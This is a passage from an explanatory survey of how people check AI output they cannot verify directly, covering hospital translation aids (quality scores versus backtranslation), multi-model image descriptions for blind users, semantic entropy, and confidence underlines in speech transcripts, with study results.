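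Language models still make left-right errors when giving directions. *LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding* (2025) reports that 49.46% of a language model's directions from map images were incorrect. Some of them described turns from the viewpoint of someone looking down at the map instead of the person walking. *Navig-AI-tion* (2026), a system that speaks directions to pedestrians, has its model draw a box around each landmark in the camera image to reduce reversals, such as placing a landmark on the right when it is on the left. This addresses an intrinsic hallucination before the walker hears it. Spoken directions would also need a replacement for HEAR's orange highlights and menus.

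In the map study, some of the incorrect directions named the wrong reference point along the path but still sent the user the right way. HEAR's detector learned to flag any phrase that doesn't match the route, even if the error wouldn't send a walker the wrong way. A detector trained to flag only the phrases that change where people end up might raise fewer useless flags, but its developers would need records of real people getting lost.

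Nobody appears to have replicated the HEAR experiment or repeated it with one of these newer generators. A repeat could not simply reuse the old detector. If a new generator got 5% of its phrases wrong instead of 21%, and the detector had roughly the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the 2023 one, precision would fall from about 42% to between 13% and 20%. At least 80% of the orange phrases on the walker's screen would then be correct.

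## Hospital translations checked by a quality score or by translating back

A physician who doesn't read a patient's language cannot check machine-translated discharge instructions. She can give them to the patient or withhold them until a human translator is available. A mistranslation may lead the patient to take the wrong dose of a drug, but withholding a good translation also does harm, because the patient may then leave with instructions only in English. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it.

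American law requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential. But professional translation commonly takes several days, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), and some physicians use Google Translate. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on this problem, with 65 physicians, 31% of whom used Google Translate at least once a month when writing discharge instructions. The experiment compared two second channels. Some physicians saw an automatic quality rating of each translation, and the others saw the translation turned back into English.

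### Judging a translation without reading it

Developers usually score a machine translation by comparing it with a human translation, called a reference. A hospital discharging a patient has no reference, because it would use a human translation if it had one. Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference. A model converts the original sentence and the translation into numbers that represent their meaning, then predicts the rating a human judge would give. It learns to do this from translations that people have already rated.

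Those ratings mostly measure general translation quality. A wrong dose may change only one word in twenty, so it may not lower the predicted rating much, even though that word matters most to the patient.

Backtranslation uses a translation system to turn the output back into English. The physician then compares the result with her original sentence. She can apply her medical knowledge to any difference, which the quality-estimation model cannot do. However, the sentence she sees has been translated twice, and she only needs to check the first translation.

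Translating back into English can add errors. One sentence in the experiment told a patient that she was in hospital because she had lost consciousness "after getting an IV placed". Translated into Chinese and back, it became "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The Chinese version says that the loss of consciousness has already happened, so the error in "lose" was introduced in the translation back into English. A physician who sees only the English may well think the Chinese translation is wrong.

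Translating back can also hide errors. Doctors use "bridge" to mean a short course of one drug that covers the patient until another takes effect. If the system translates it as the Chinese word for a structure over a river, translating that word back gives "bridge" again, and the physician sees her original phrase.

For these reasons, translation researchers have long distrusted the method. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found that it predicted neither the overall quality of a translation system nor whether a particular text would translate well. In *SemMT* (2020), researchers inspected 500 round trips between English and Chinese and found that 265 contained a mistranslation. For each of these, they had to work out by hand which of the two passes was at fault.

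How well translating back reveals errors depends partly on how the original is compared with the back-translation. Early studies counted matching words, which penalises harmless paraphrases. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, compared meanings, using numerical representations of the sentences. Their scores agreed with human judgements better than those of any quality-estimation entry in a 2019 research competition, and the choice of system used to translate back made little difference. A physician reading two English sentences also compares meanings, so the early studies may underestimate how well the check works for her.

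Even comparing the spelling of a text with that of its backtranslation can find many errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. A reviewer who read the 20% of translations whose backtranslations matched the originals least would find 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the translations she read would contain a major error. Using a simpler score without backtranslation, she would find slightly more (71.0%), mostly the same errors.

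### The experiment with 65 physicians

Mehandru and colleagues took 28 sentences from six real emergency-department discharge instructions, favouring complex sentences and words with several meanings, and used Google Translate to translate them into simplified Chinese. Three bilingual physicians then judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning adequately and rated its clinical risk on a five-step scale from insignificant to life-threatening. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as moderate risk or higher.

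None of the 65 physicians knew Chinese. They first judged all 28 translations without help, saying whether they would give each one to a patient who reads only Chinese and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same translations again with one randomly assigned aid, which was quality estimation for 30 physicians and backtranslation for 35. They all had to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to disregard legal requirements.

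The quality-estimation model, COMET-QE, produces a score between −1 and 1, which Mehandru and colleagues converted into three labels. From highest to lowest, these were: the translation's meaning was consistent with the source, it kept most of the meaning, or it missed significant parts. They set the cut-offs using one bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. The middle label covered only scores between 0.072 and 0.101, but ten of the 28 translations fell within that range.

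Six of the ten translations that received that label were inadequate, and five carried a moderate or higher risk, even though the label sounds like mild approval. Of the 14 with the top label, four were inadequate and two were risky. A physician who read the labels literally and withheld only the translations with the lowest one would have stopped just two of the nine risky translations.

### Confidence-weighted accuracy

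The main measure of success combines whether a decision was right with how sure the physician was:

confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/*S*) × the sum, over all sentences, of *r* × *c*/5

Here *S* is the number of sentences, *c* is the stated confidence, and *r* is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. A right decision means sharing an adequate translation or withholding an inadequate one. A right decision with confidence 4 adds 0.8 to the sum, and a wrong one with confidence 5 subtracts 1. Mehandru and colleagues evidently multiplied their results by 100, so the scale runs from −100 to 100, and someone who decided by coin toss would score about 0.

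Among physicians given quality labels, the average rose significantly, from 11.2 to 19.6 (*p* = 0.03). Among those given backtranslation, it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. The final gap of 11.0 points between the groups was highly significant, but 3.3 points of it existed before either group had an aid.

All four averages are low. If every physician had stated a confidence of 3, a score of 8.6 would mean 57% of decisions were right, and 19.6 would mean 66%. Slightly more than half of the translations were adequate, so someone who handed over all 28 with complete confidence would have scored 7.1, about the same as the backtranslation group.

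The baseline always came first, and the second round used the same sentences, so practice may explain part of the gain with quality labels. The backtranslation group had the same practice and did not improve, but backtranslation may have hurt their performance enough to cancel out a gain from practice. The comparison between the two aids is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them.

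### The dangerous sentences

The order reversed on the translations with higher clinical risk. Mehandru and colleagues report the share of correct decisions for seven sentences, six of which are among the nine higher-risk ones.

| What the instruction told the patient | Clinical risk | Right with backtranslation | Right with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vasovagal response made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
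| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Take Norco for pain, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Restart two epilepsy drugs and add a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Avoid certain painkillers | Mild | 31% | 23% |

On the six risky sentences, the backtranslation group was right 87% of the time on average and the other group 46%. These are selected examples, so the gap over all nine may be smaller, but the backtranslation group also did significantly better across the higher-risk sentences as a whole.

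The antibiotic sentence specified doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day, each for seven days. Nearly every physician who saw the backtranslation withheld the translation, while almost half of the others would have given it to the patient. COMET-QE must have given this translation the middle label, because both translations with high clinical risk, this one and the sentence about the knee, received it. Physicians who saw that label learned that most of the meaning had survived, but they could not tell whether the missing part was a dose.

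The original epilepsy sentence recommended two long-term drugs and "1 week of clonazepam bridge". A human translator rendered Google's Chinese version back into English as "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure", followed by advice that ended in "Clonazepam-am-bridge". This was the only translation that the bilingual physicians rated life-threatening, and COMET-QE gave it the lowest label. The score had worked as intended, yet about six of the 30 physicians who saw that label would still have given the translation to the patient. Only one of 35 in the backtranslation group would have done so. A strange English sentence seems to be a more persuasive warning than a general statement that parts are missing.

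Both aids failed on the last sentence in the table, which told the patient to avoid aspirin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Only 31% of the backtranslation group and 23% of the quality-score group decided correctly. The paper lists the clinical risk as mild but does not state whether the translation was adequate, and some translations with some risk counted as adequate. If this one was inadequate, about seven in ten physicians with a backtranslation would have given it to the patient, as one would expect if the backtranslation had hidden the error. If it was adequate, about seven in ten would have withheld a usable warning from the patient.

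### Accepting good translations and stopping harmful ones

The backtranslation group did much better on the dangerous sentences but scored lower overall. Mehandru and colleagues found that physicians with backtranslations scored higher than those with quality labels on inadequate translations but lower on adequate ones, which explains the lower overall score. Backtranslation may therefore have worked partly by making physicians more suspicious of translations in general. If the English that comes back is usually a little odd, a physician will withhold many translations, including the bad ones.

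An average that counts every decision equally cannot show whether that suspicion is worthwhile. Three simple rules for sharing the 28 translations illustrate this. A physician who shares only those with the top label is right 19 times. She withholds five good translations and shares two of the nine risky ones. A second physician, who also shares those with the middle label, is right 17 times, only two fewer. She withholds just one good translation but shares seven risky ones. A third shares nothing, so her patients receive no harmful translations but no useful ones either. She is right only 13 times, fewer than someone who shares everything.

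The best rule depends on how much harm each of the two mistakes does. Moving from the first rule to the third withholds ten more good translations to stop two more risky ones. If only the risky errors matter, the third rule is better when handing over a risky translation does more than five times the harm of withholding a good one. That seems likely for a wrong dose of an epilepsy drug, but probably not for a reminder to drink fluids that the interpreter has already given aloud.

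Other translation studies also found serious errors that average ratings obscured. Martos and colleagues had professional translators rate translated instructions from a children's hospital. The machine translations into Chinese averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, but 52% of their sections contained an error that the raters expected to harm the patient or to impair or delay care. In one section, a warning to check the position of a feeding tube became a warning to check a test tube. Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four discharge instructions in three languages. Their average ratings were close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50. The translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's output and five in the output of the other two, though four instructions are far too few to rank the systems.

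Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids, since each helps where the other is weak, but no physician in the experiment saw both. It is unclear how well the result carries over to other texts. The experiment used one language pair and one translation system, and its nine risky sentences are a small basis for conclusions about risky sentences in general, however many physicians read them. The selection also made errors unusually common, with 32% of sentences carrying a risk of significant harm. Earlier research cited in the paper found such a risk in 8% of Google's Chinese translations of sentences from discharge instructions and 2% of its Spanish ones. Where most translations are good, withholding good ones becomes the more frequent mistake, and backtranslation would look worse.

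The physicians most wanted a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter in medicine. They did not ask for either aid in its present form.

### Highlights, explanations, backtranslations and questions

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested aids closer to that wish, though with members of the public. The 72 participants could read English well but little or no Spanish. Each saw 20 sentences of Covid-19 guidance with a Spanish translation and decided whether it was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Half the translations were safe. Most of the unsafe ones contained a critical error that researchers had inserted deliberately, such as altered or missing information. After each decision, the participant saw one of four aids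 and decided again.

The first of these aids coloured the words that a quality-estimation model marked as errors, with different colours for minor, major and critical ones. The second was an assessment of one or two sentences by Llama-3, a language model from Meta. The third was a backtranslation. For the fourth, Llama-3 wrote questions about the English sentence and answered each one twice, from the original and from the backtranslation. A table showed the paired answers in orange if they matched and in blue if they didn't. If the translation gave the wrong date for the start of a pandemic, the two answers to a question about that date would differ.

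| Aid | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Safe translations shared | Unsafe translations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all participants) | 62.2% | – | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

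Every aid except the highlights produced a significant improvement. The paper reports relative gains of 9.3% for explanations (5.9 percentage points), 18.7% for backtranslation (11.3 points) and 16.1% for the question table (10.6 points).

The question table and backtranslation improved people's accuracy equally. This is unsurprising, since the table's second column of answers comes from a backtranslation and will miss any error that translating back hides. Ki and colleagues conclude that the table worked best, and the people who received it did have the highest final accuracy. But they were already the most accurate before they saw it, and their final lead over the backtranslation group was not significant.

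The highlights helped little because they marked Spanish words. A walker could compare HEAR's orange phrases with the room around her, but a person who reads no Spanish has nothing to compare the marked words with. One participant called the highlights useless because they did not show what the marked words meant. Many critical marks still suggest a bad translation, but people made little use of this crude signal.

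Written explanations changed people's minds most often. They led participants to withhold 45 unsafe translations they had meant to share, but also to share 17 unsafe ones they had meant to withhold and to withhold 31 safe ones they had meant to share. That made 48 harmful reversals, compared with 26 for backtranslation. Participants still rated the two aids equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, so a hospital that chose between them by asking its staff would not notice the difference.

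Backtranslation had a different effect here than it did with the physicians. It helped people about as much with safe translations as with unsafe ones, and they still shared almost four in ten of the unsafe ones. One likely reason is that Spanish is much closer to English than Chinese is, so a good translation still looks good when translated back, and readers have less cause for general suspicion. The deliberate errors may also have been subtler than Google's genuine ones, which could produce obvious nonsense such as "seizure of seizure". These participants also had no medical training to help them recognize which differences were dangerous.

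A backtranslation can also reassure people without cause. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021) reports an experiment in which people wrote messages for translation into a language they did not know. Seeing backtranslations greatly increased their confidence in the translations, which were no better. The physicians showed no such effect. Those who had seen backtranslations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at work at only 1.6 out of 5, which seems reasonable given what they had read.

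Each group in the study by Ki and colleagues had only 18 people, and participants always made their unaided decision first, as the physicians did. Half of the translations were unsafe, a higher share than most users would encounter.

### Better translators and scarce reviewers

How much these aids would help a hospital depends on the language. Martos and colleagues compared professional translations of 148 sections from real discharge instructions with translations by Microsoft's dedicated translation system. The hospital had also considered a language model, but its staff preferred the dedicated system in early tests and worried that a language model would hallucinate. The second and third columns below show how many sections contained an error likely to harm the patient or to impair or delay care.

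The last two columns are a rough projection, assuming an aid as good as COMET-QE was in the physicians' experiment. If every label below the top one counts as a flag, COMET-QE flagged nine of the 13 inadequate translations and five of the 15 adequate ones in that experiment.

| Language | Harmful errors, machine | Harmful errors, professional | Flagged sections that would be harmful | Unflagged sections that would be harmful |
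|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 14% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 59% | 24% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 69% | 33% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 96% | 84% |

In Somali, almost every flag would be correct, but the flags would be nearly useless because most of the unflagged sections would also contain a harmful error. The hospital should not use that system for Somali. In Spanish, six of every seven flags would be false, and the machine already matches the professional translators. An aid could change the most decisions in Chinese and Vietnamese, but a quarter to a third of the sections it passed would still contain a harmful error. The projection probably overestimates how well the flags would work in Somali, since a quality-estimation model also has less text to learn from in a language with few digital sources.

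Language models have produced better results in some languages. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 emergency instructions into Spanish. Physicians and interpreters gave average ratings between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer objected to the word for "concussion" in one translation, but a second review found that translation acceptable. Even with no unacceptable translations in a sample of 100, the true rate of unacceptable translations could be as high as about 3%. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but did less well in Russian. They put the potential for clinical harm at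 6% or less.

AI translation is weaker in some other languages. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 20 texts in six languages, with linguists, clinicians and family caregivers as judges. Its overall quality matched that of professional translators in Bengali (3.6 compared with 3.5) but was well below theirs in Armenian (2.4 compared with 3.6). The language models in all these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may have narrowed the gap, but a hospital would have to check that for each language it serves.

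Brewster and colleagues also tested a more expensive second channel, a linguist who reads the machine's output and corrects it. The judges rated the corrected texts at least as highly overall as professional translations in all six languages, although the Somali ones were weaker in adequacy and fluency. Correcting took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. It saved little time in Armenian, where the machine did badly and patients most needed the corrections, taking 11.2 minutes compared with 13.0.

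A hospital with too few linguists could use a quality score or an automatic backtranslation to decide which pages the linguists read first. At the rates in the Pali test, a linguist who had time to read a fifth of the pages would find about two thirds of the major errors, and the remaining third would reach patients.

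## Image descriptions for blind users, compared across several models

A blind person can photograph a medicine bottle, a letter or a room, and a phone app will describe the picture aloud. Two well-known apps are Microsoft's Seeing AI and Be My AI, which uses an OpenAI language model. Blind people increasingly use such tools instead of human volunteers, according to *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026). The user cannot compare the description with the photograph, just as the physicians in the hospital experiment could not compare a Chinese translation with the English original. But she can give the same photograph to several models, and if their descriptions conflict, at least one of them is probably wrong. A 2025 research prototype automates this comparison by merging nine descriptions of a photograph into one.

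### How blind people check descriptions

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, about how they deal with errors in these apps. Many learn an app's weaknesses by testing it where they already know the answer. One participant used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands the bar did not sell. Experienced users also recognise typical misreadings, such as "dot corn" for "dot com", and correct them automatically.

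Other checks use touch, hearing or another person. An app identified one participant's shopping as ice pops or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel three corn cobs through the wrapping. Another participant asked a colleague whether the staff room really had a vending machine, which it did. The same participant had Be My AI read out their work phone's extension number, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor instead.

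Participants also compared one app with another, or a phone app with an old portable scanner, but sometimes this didn't help. When one participant photographed a room, two apps gave conflicting descriptions, and it was unclear whether an object was a clock, a hat or neither.

Some of these checks are more independent of the app than others. Touching an object or dialling a number doesn't depend on the photograph. Taking a new photograph can fix an error caused by blur or bad framing. Asking a second app about the same photograph helps only if that app doesn't make the same mistake.

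Participants disagreed about whether apps should state their confidence. An app had described one participant's cat as a rattlesnake, and that participant would have preferred to hear "10% rattlesnake". Another objected that an app cannot calculate its own accuracy without the original to compare with. This objection is largely right, although an app can measure how consistent its answers are.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

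The best recent figures come from a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. In late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks and produced 551 diary entries. The first description of a photograph contained no hallucination in 91.8% of cases, but the app limited these descriptions to one sentence, which leaves little room for errors.

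The app did worse when people asked follow-up questions. It gave false information in 22.2% of its answers and declined to answer in another 10.8%. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained a hallucination. Errors such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time or a dose given as 100 mg instead of 200 mg were hard to notice.

Participants nevertheless rated their trust in the app 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction 4.13. Low satisfaction ratings typically came from people who already knew something about the right answer. Unnoticed errors would not have lowered the ratings, so satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy here.

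GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody appears to have published a comparable field study of 2026 models. If the pattern still holds, a second channel is more useful when the AI reads a label than when it describes a room. The detector in the opening section's example had a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. At those rates, about 26% of its flags on first descriptions would mark real errors, compared with about 68% of its flags on answers about text and graphics.

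### Turning disagreement into a score

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Answers based on good evidence should keep the same meaning, while guesses are more likely to vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to detect confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them.

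The detector first asks the model the same question several times. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes that judgement. Finally, the detector calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, *p*₂ the share in the second, and so on. This simpler version only counts answers. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which are unavailable for many commercial models. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

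Suppose an app asks a model ten times how strong the tablets in a photograph are. Six answers mean 200 mg, three mean 100 mg and one means 250 mg. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It can range from 0, if all ten answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, if each means something different. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.39. The answers must be grouped by meaning, because otherwise "200 mg" and "Each tablet contains 200 milligrams" would count as a disagreement.

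Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on text-only questions. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, it ranked the wrong one as more doubtful about 79% of the time. The same calculation without grouping answers by meaning did so 69% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. Some false alarms came from grouping too strictly. For example, the detector treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

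A long image description can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so its claims would need to be checked separately, much as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that takes less, by estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal state while it produces a single answer. But an app that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't access that state. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable on its own because the underlying probabilities can change a lot when the model changes slightly.

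### Errors that several models share

Agreement can hide an error, as when the recipe apps in the opening section all misread the same smudge. If a model gives the same wrong dose ten times, the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with such systematic errors.

Comparing answers from different models catches errors that only one of them makes, but the models may share other errors because they have learned similar expectations about the world. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) edited 118 photographs to remove a part that the object would normally have, such as a drain hole, and asked ten models whether the part was visible. Every model recognised the part at least 93% of the time in the original photographs, but accuracy on the edited ones ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

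Guo and colleagues do not report how often the models failed on the same photographs, but their figures allow rough estimates for those two models and GPT-5.2, which was right 57.6% of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would report the missing part as present in about 6% of the photographs. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be about 25%. The test is small, and it is deliberately hard, so shared errors should be rarer in everyday photographs. Still, a blind person might well want to know whether a part has broken off.

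Models can agree even without an image. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports asking seven models which of four things was visible in an image they had not been given. Four chose "a person's arm". This is only an illustration, since if all seven had guessed at random, at least four would have picked the same option more than a quarter of the time.

A different kind of program may therefore give a more useful second opinion than another language model. Guo and colleagues also tested two programs designed only to find objects in images. These programs were no better overall, but they made different mistakes, often missing parts that were there. The participant with the portable scanner already used this approach.

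### Merging nine descriptions into one

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a prototype that compares descriptions automatically. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe a photograph three times, using the same prompt. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into atomic facts, which are small, self-contained claims such as "the shirt is red". It groups facts about the same thing and joins conflicting versions with "or". The prototype then summarizes agreements, disagreements and unique mentions, which are details that only some of the descriptions contain.

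In one example, the image shows a living room with a coffee table. The table's top is marble in all three GPT-4o descriptions, glass in all three Claude descriptions, and marble in two Gemini descriptions but wood in the other. The merged description therefore has a "marble or glass or wood top" and can include the number of descriptions that mention each material.

This example shows why it helps to use more than one model. GPT-4o's answers alone would have a semantic entropy of 0, and so would Claude's, although the two models contradict each other. Someone who asked the same app three times would have seen no reason to doubt the answer.

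The prototype keeps all three versions instead of taking a vote and reporting only marble, which five of the nine descriptions supported. This lets the user apply information that the models lack. One participant pointed out that if one model describes a medicine bottle as square and another as round, a person holding the bottle knows which is right.

### The experiment with 15 blind participants

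Chen and colleagues tested the prototype with 15 people who used screen readers, programs that read on-screen text aloud. Nine were totally blind and six could perceive some light. Each participant judged nine images, three with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged description and its summary.

The study used nine images chosen to be difficult. Three involved tasks that models often get wrong, such as reading numbers off a map. Three were poor photographs, including one of a medicine bottle. The last three raised questions of taste, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched. Participants had up to four minutes per image to name any claims in the description that seemed wrong, speculative or subjective, and then rated how reliable the description was.

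| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flags on wrong or speculative claims | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Flags on sound claims | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Precision | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description as with a single one, and their flags were no less precise. Precision rose from 78% to 88%, but this could easily be chance, because the 78% is based on only 23 flags. The number of flags per image includes a few on opinions and some irrelevant comments, which the precision figures leave out.

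People with a single description had little evidence for judging whether it was correct. More than half of their flags (13 of 24) were complaints about missing detail, which is weak evidence of an error. One participant judged a bar graph's description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although the graph was one of the images with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, participants could look for contradictions. Inconsistency was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the merged description.

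The comparison nevertheless exaggerates how much better people became at finding errors, because the merged description exposes them to more errors. Suppose one of the nine descriptions misreads a price. Someone who receives one of the nine at random has a one-in-nine chance of hearing the wrong price, while someone with the merged description always hears it, next to the right one, and can flag it. The larger number of wrong claims also makes it easier to flag with high precision.

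Chen and colleagues didn't report the share of errors in each format that participants caught, which would be a fairer measure. They also didn't ask participants to make decisions. A person who hears that a tablet contains "100 or 200 mg" knows she needs help but still doesn't know the dose.

Participants wrongly flagged some correct claims because they treated a missing detail as a contradiction. The map showed how many Americans have ancestors from each European country, and the descriptions mentioned different countries. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania because only some models had mentioned it. The prototype lists unique mentions separately from disagreements, which should help people tell the two apart.

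Comparing descriptions can also reveal a detail that only one model mentions. One participant, who often posts photographs online, learned from one model that the subject of a picture was out of focus. He thought he would have missed this with ChatGPT alone.

An accurate description can still be of little use if it leaves things out. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people listened to scripted descriptions of 3D models, asked questions and rebuilt the models in clay. They got a general impression of the objects but struggled to specify changes, partly because they did not know which features to ask about. Comparing descriptions from several AI models helps with such omissions only if at least one description includes the missing feature.

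### Listening time and cost

A sighted reader can glance back and forth between nine descriptions, but a screen reader reads them one after another. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too much to process, and several had trouble remembering the earlier descriptions. If each description were 120 words long, a participant would have to listen at 270 words a minute just to hear all nine within the four-minute limit. The limit may therefore have made the list look less useful than it would be to someone with more time.

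Eleven participants liked the summary format best. The merged description is more detailed, and three people found it overwhelming. Participants always had both during the test, so the results don't show whether the summary alone would have worked as well.

Even the counts take time to hear, because the screen reader may read something like "3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini" after each version of a claim. Five participants liked the counts best because they showed where the models differed. Four preferred percentages, two preferred phrases such as "well-supported", and four wanted none of these.

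The prototype also needs nine model calls to describe one photograph, and more to merge and summarise the results. The user has to wait for the slowest description and then for the merging. A private photograph, such as one of a bank letter, would go to three companies instead of one. The model that merges the descriptions can also make mistakes, and might drop a real disagreement or create a false one.

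Asking each model several times is excessive for finding a red shirt but reasonable for checking a dose. A design with fewer requests would ask each model once and request more descriptions only if the first three conflict or the user wants to be sure. In the coffee-table example, one description from each model would always have revealed the conflict between marble and glass. It is unclear how many of the experiment's errors three descriptions would have exposed.

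A detector could instead compare a single description with the photograph. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition to build such detectors. Entrants had to estimate the probability that each character of a model's answer was part of a hallucination. They also had to classify the error, for example as an invention or as a wrong description of something visible. An app could read the doubtful words in a different voice. This would add almost no listening time, but unlike the merged description, it would not offer an alternative to those words.

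### Lower trust and better-placed trust

For these images, the fall in perceived reliability was probably an improvement. Before the test, participants had rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 on the same seven-point scale. They then rated single descriptions of unusually difficult images higher than that, which suggests that people trust a fluent description too much when they have nothing to compare it with.

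But the experiment did not include a set of easy images with reliably correct descriptions, so it cannot show whether trust would have fallen for those too. In the diary study, more than nine in ten first descriptions contained no hallucination. If hearing several versions made people equally suspicious of these descriptions, they would waste time checking good ones or stop using them. Something similar may have happened to the physicians who withheld many adequate translations after seeing backtranslations.

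With the merged description, participants wrongly doubted a claim only 13 times over 45 images, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows they were not simply rejecting everything. However, this count includes only the doubts they chose to mention within four minutes, and they rated the reliability of the description as a whole.

That overall rating may also hide an increase in trust. One participant felt "pretty secure" about the claims on which all the models agreed. This is sensible when the models make different mistakes. But if they all make the same one, such as reporting a missing part as present, this trust would make the error harder to catch than in a single description. Researchers testing for this would need some photographs that all the models describe correctly and some that they all get wrong in the same way. They would also have to ask participants which claims they would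 act on.

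## Speech transcripts with doubtful words underlined

A hearing person who corrects a speech transcript can check it against the recording, unlike a blind user, who cannot check a description against the photograph. Many speech recognisers, the programs that turn speech into text, attach a confidence score to every word. This makes a second channel easy to add, because an editing program can underline the words with low scores, as a spelling checker underlines misspellings. In the main experiment on this idea, 36 people corrected transcripts with and without underlines, and the underlines did not help them remove more errors. This result may not apply to deaf people who read live captions, because they cannot use the sound in the same way.

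### Where a word's confidence comes from

A modern recogniser is a neural network that takes in sound and writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a raw score, *z*. A formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of candidate 1 = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)

The recogniser usually writes the most probable candidate word and uses that probability as its confidence. Suppose a lecturer says "fifteen", and the recogniser gives "fifty" a raw score of 6, "fifteen" a raw score of 3, and every other candidate a far lower score. It writes "fifty" with a confidence of 0.95. An editing program that underlines words with a confidence below 0.9 does not underline this error.

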